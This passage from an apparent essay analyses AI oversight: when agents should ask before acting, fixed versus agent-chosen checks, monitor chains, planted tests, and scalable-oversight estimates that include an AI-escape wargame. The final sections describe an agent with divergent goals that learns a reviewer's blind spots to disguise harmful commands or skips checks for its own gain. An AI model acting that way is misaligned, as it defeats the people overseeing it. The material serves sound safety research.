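If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

### Checks the agent chooses and checks fixed from outside

A designer can instead decide in advance which actions people will check. Suppose that half of the agent's commands work with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.99, and that an accurate check costs $1. Ideally, people would check only the riskier half.

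| Rule | Riskier commands | Safer commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses, with accurate estimates | $8 | $9.50 | $8.75 |
| Engineer checks everything | $8 | $8.90 | $8.45 |
| Engineer checks a random fifth, agent never asks | $5.60 | $9.38 | $7.49 |
| Agent chooses, but thinks every command is 0.99 | $5 | $9.50 | $7.25 |

Checking everything costs 30 cents more per command than leaving the choice to an agent with accurate estimates, but it brings in $1.20 more than leaving the choice to an overconfident one. If the agent must be one or the other, the designer should have the engineer check everything when the chance that the agent is overconfident is more than one in five.

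A fixed rule for how much to check ends the agent's regress. An agent that chooses its own checks has to estimate what each check is worth, and could then ask whether that estimate needs checking too. An agent following a fixed rule doesn't have to make these estimates. As with other stopping rules, the designer decides how much the agent should check, and can spread the effort of deciding over many commands.

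Random checks also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of itself. Checking a fifth of the commands directly adds only 24 cents per command. But after 100 of the riskier commands, the designer has about 20 results, which may be enough for the designer to detect the agent's overconfidence and change the rule.

Designers can also leave the choice to the agent and adjust its incentives. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Asking and overseeing can each carry a penalty. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot make the human worse off. They treat these conditions as requirements for the designer to meet.

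In one of the simulations, the human knew only how to avoid immediate danger and not where the agent was going. The agent still learned to ask near hazards and act without asking elsewhere, and the human learned to oversee it only near hazards. Training two language models as agent and human also reduced safety violations in tasks that used software tools. But the theorem concerns changes that really benefit the agent, and an agent with a poor self-model may skip a check because it wrongly expects to benefit.

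*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) removes the decision whether to defer from the agent's reward calculation. Its agent has five utility functions, and deference to people ranks strictly above the reward for completing a task. An estimate of 0.99 or 0.9999 would then make no difference to whether the agent defers. Ryan Carey made a related argument in a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey favoured systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works. The off-switch result requires all of the agent's initial beliefs to be sound.

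### Who checks the checker?

A fixed check ends the agent's regress but can start another one for the overseer. The engineer may be careless, so the company might want a supervisor to check the engineer, and then someone to check the supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "who will guard the guardians?", to AI systems that oversee other AI systems. It proposes a program that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. The program may refuse or narrow an action, but only the person can approve one that the rules don't already allow.

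The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up Juvenal's question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He proposed arranging the guardians in a circle, where B monitors A, C monitors how B does this, and A monitors how C does that. Three people are enough for everyone to be monitored. But Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guardians in a circle have indirect control over their own monitors. For example, A could overlook C's laziness if C agreed to overlook B's leniency towards A.

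*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the work. A 2010 version of the paper introduces it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the day's bills because she has no time to do it herself. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look either.

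Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Suppose counting costs Bob $1 worth of effort, Ann takes money one night in ten, and the till is otherwise correct. Rahman's formula gives a payment of $10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $1.11 for correctly reporting none. If Bob counts, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. If he always gives the same answer without counting, he also averages $1, whichever answer he picks. Slightly higher payments make counting the better choice.

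Nobody has to check Bob's answer, because Ann already knows whether she took the money. Rahman points out that similar tests are common. Airport security managers add images of bombs to the X-ray screens that inspectors watch. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, includes images of known quality among those that workers judge. A company could likewise slip commands it knows are harmful into the queue that its engineer or AI overseer reviews.

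Bob might still find a lazier way to count. If this would change his reports, Ann can design a test that discourages it. If no test could reveal the difference, Bob detects missing money just as well with the lazier method, so she can let him use it. The same reasoning applies to any still lazier method, and the sequence ends if Bob has only finitely many methods.

However, the payment for finding a mismatch would rise to $100 if Ann took money only one night in 100. The scheme also fails if Bob learns in advance when she has taken money. Rahman acknowledges that the contract doesn't protect against such collusion.

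Strulovici shows how much damage collusion can do in a long chain, where each monitor investigates the previous one's accusation. Any two neighbours can make a deal, and investigations sometimes fail to uncover wrongdoing. Two requirements then push the rewards up:

- The reward for exposing a neighbour must be at least as large as the neighbour's fine. Otherwise the two do better by hiding the discovery and sharing the money they save.
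- The fine for a false accusation must be larger than the reward for making one, because the next monitor won't always discover the lie.

Suppose each monitor investigates honestly but detects a false accusation only half the time. The fine must then be at least twice the reward, and the next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine. If the first monitor's reward is $100, the eleventh monitor's must be at least $102,400. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly, because each one's honesty depends on the next.

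This result assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. Other arrangements may make deals harder. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, find that an employer can benefit from randomizing a monitor's rewards and telling only the monitor what they are, although the benefit depends on what the other parties already know.

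### Chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Some AI researchers hope to use a different kind of chain, in which people verify a fairly weak AI system, which helps verify a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so even with a 90% chance of success at each step, a chain of five steps succeeds only 59% of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains might work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They measured general capability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 10 games out of 11. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, using the best number of steps in each case.

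| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Guessing would succeed half the time in Debate, so a 51.7% success rate is hardly better than chance. Engels and colleagues find that success generally falls as the gap widens.

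Adding steps makes each one easier, because it narrows the gap between neighbours, but it also adds another chance to fail. Whether this helps depends on how the game treats players of equal general capability. If the overseer then has a 400-point advantage in the game itself, and both sides improve at the same rate, the Elo formula gives these results for a total gap of 400 points:

| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
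|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best in this case, where the overseer has an advantage. Without that advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. A chain therefore works best for tasks where catching a deception is easier than carrying it out.

These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains from single-step games, assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next. They also told the opponents to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far less capable than current models.

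### When the agent and the overseer want different things

Checking resembles other forms of deliberation as long as errors are accidental. Suppose the engineer approves every good command but misses one bad command in ten. The remaining expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × $40, or 40 cents per command. A second engineer who costs $1 per command isn't worth hiring, even if they are perfect, and a supervisor for the second engineer would be worth still less. The company can stop after one level of checking for the same reason an agent can stop thinking when the next computation would cost more than the most it could gain.

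This calculation assumes that the engineer misses a random tenth of the bad commands. If a second reviewer misses the same commands, as might happen when both reviewers are copies of one model, the second check catches nothing more. An agent whose goals differ from the company's could learn what the engineer tends to miss and disguise every harmful command accordingly. If one command in ten is still harmful, the expected loss rises from 40 cents to $4 per command. An agent's own calculations can also contain errors, but those errors aren't disguised to get past its next calculation.

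Better self-knowledge doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent earns $10 whenever its command runs, whatever happens to the company's records. It expects $9 if it asks the engineer, who would block one command in ten, and $10 if it doesn't ask. Even if asking is free, the check is worth $4 to the company but costs the agent $1. With a perfectly accurate self-model, the agent would still conclude that it does better by avoiding the check. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, so it doesn't cover this agent. The company would have to change what the agent is rewarded for, or use a check that the agent can't skip.

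Checks on such an agent can also be valuable because the prospect of an inspection can change what the agent does beforehand, whereas a computation helps only if its result might change the decision. Suppose the agent gains $10 from a harmful command but loses $60 if an inspector catches it. Inspecting one command in five creates an expected penalty of $12, which is more than the gain, so the agent does better not to issue the command. The inspectors then find nothing, and their work may look like a waste of money even though it prevented the harm.

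The inspectors may also lose their skills. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor who has to keep investing in the ability to detect manipulation. In the model, the monitor lets this ability decay, even though maintaining it could prevent manipulation forever. Planted errors like Ann's would show the company whether its inspectors could still find real errors.
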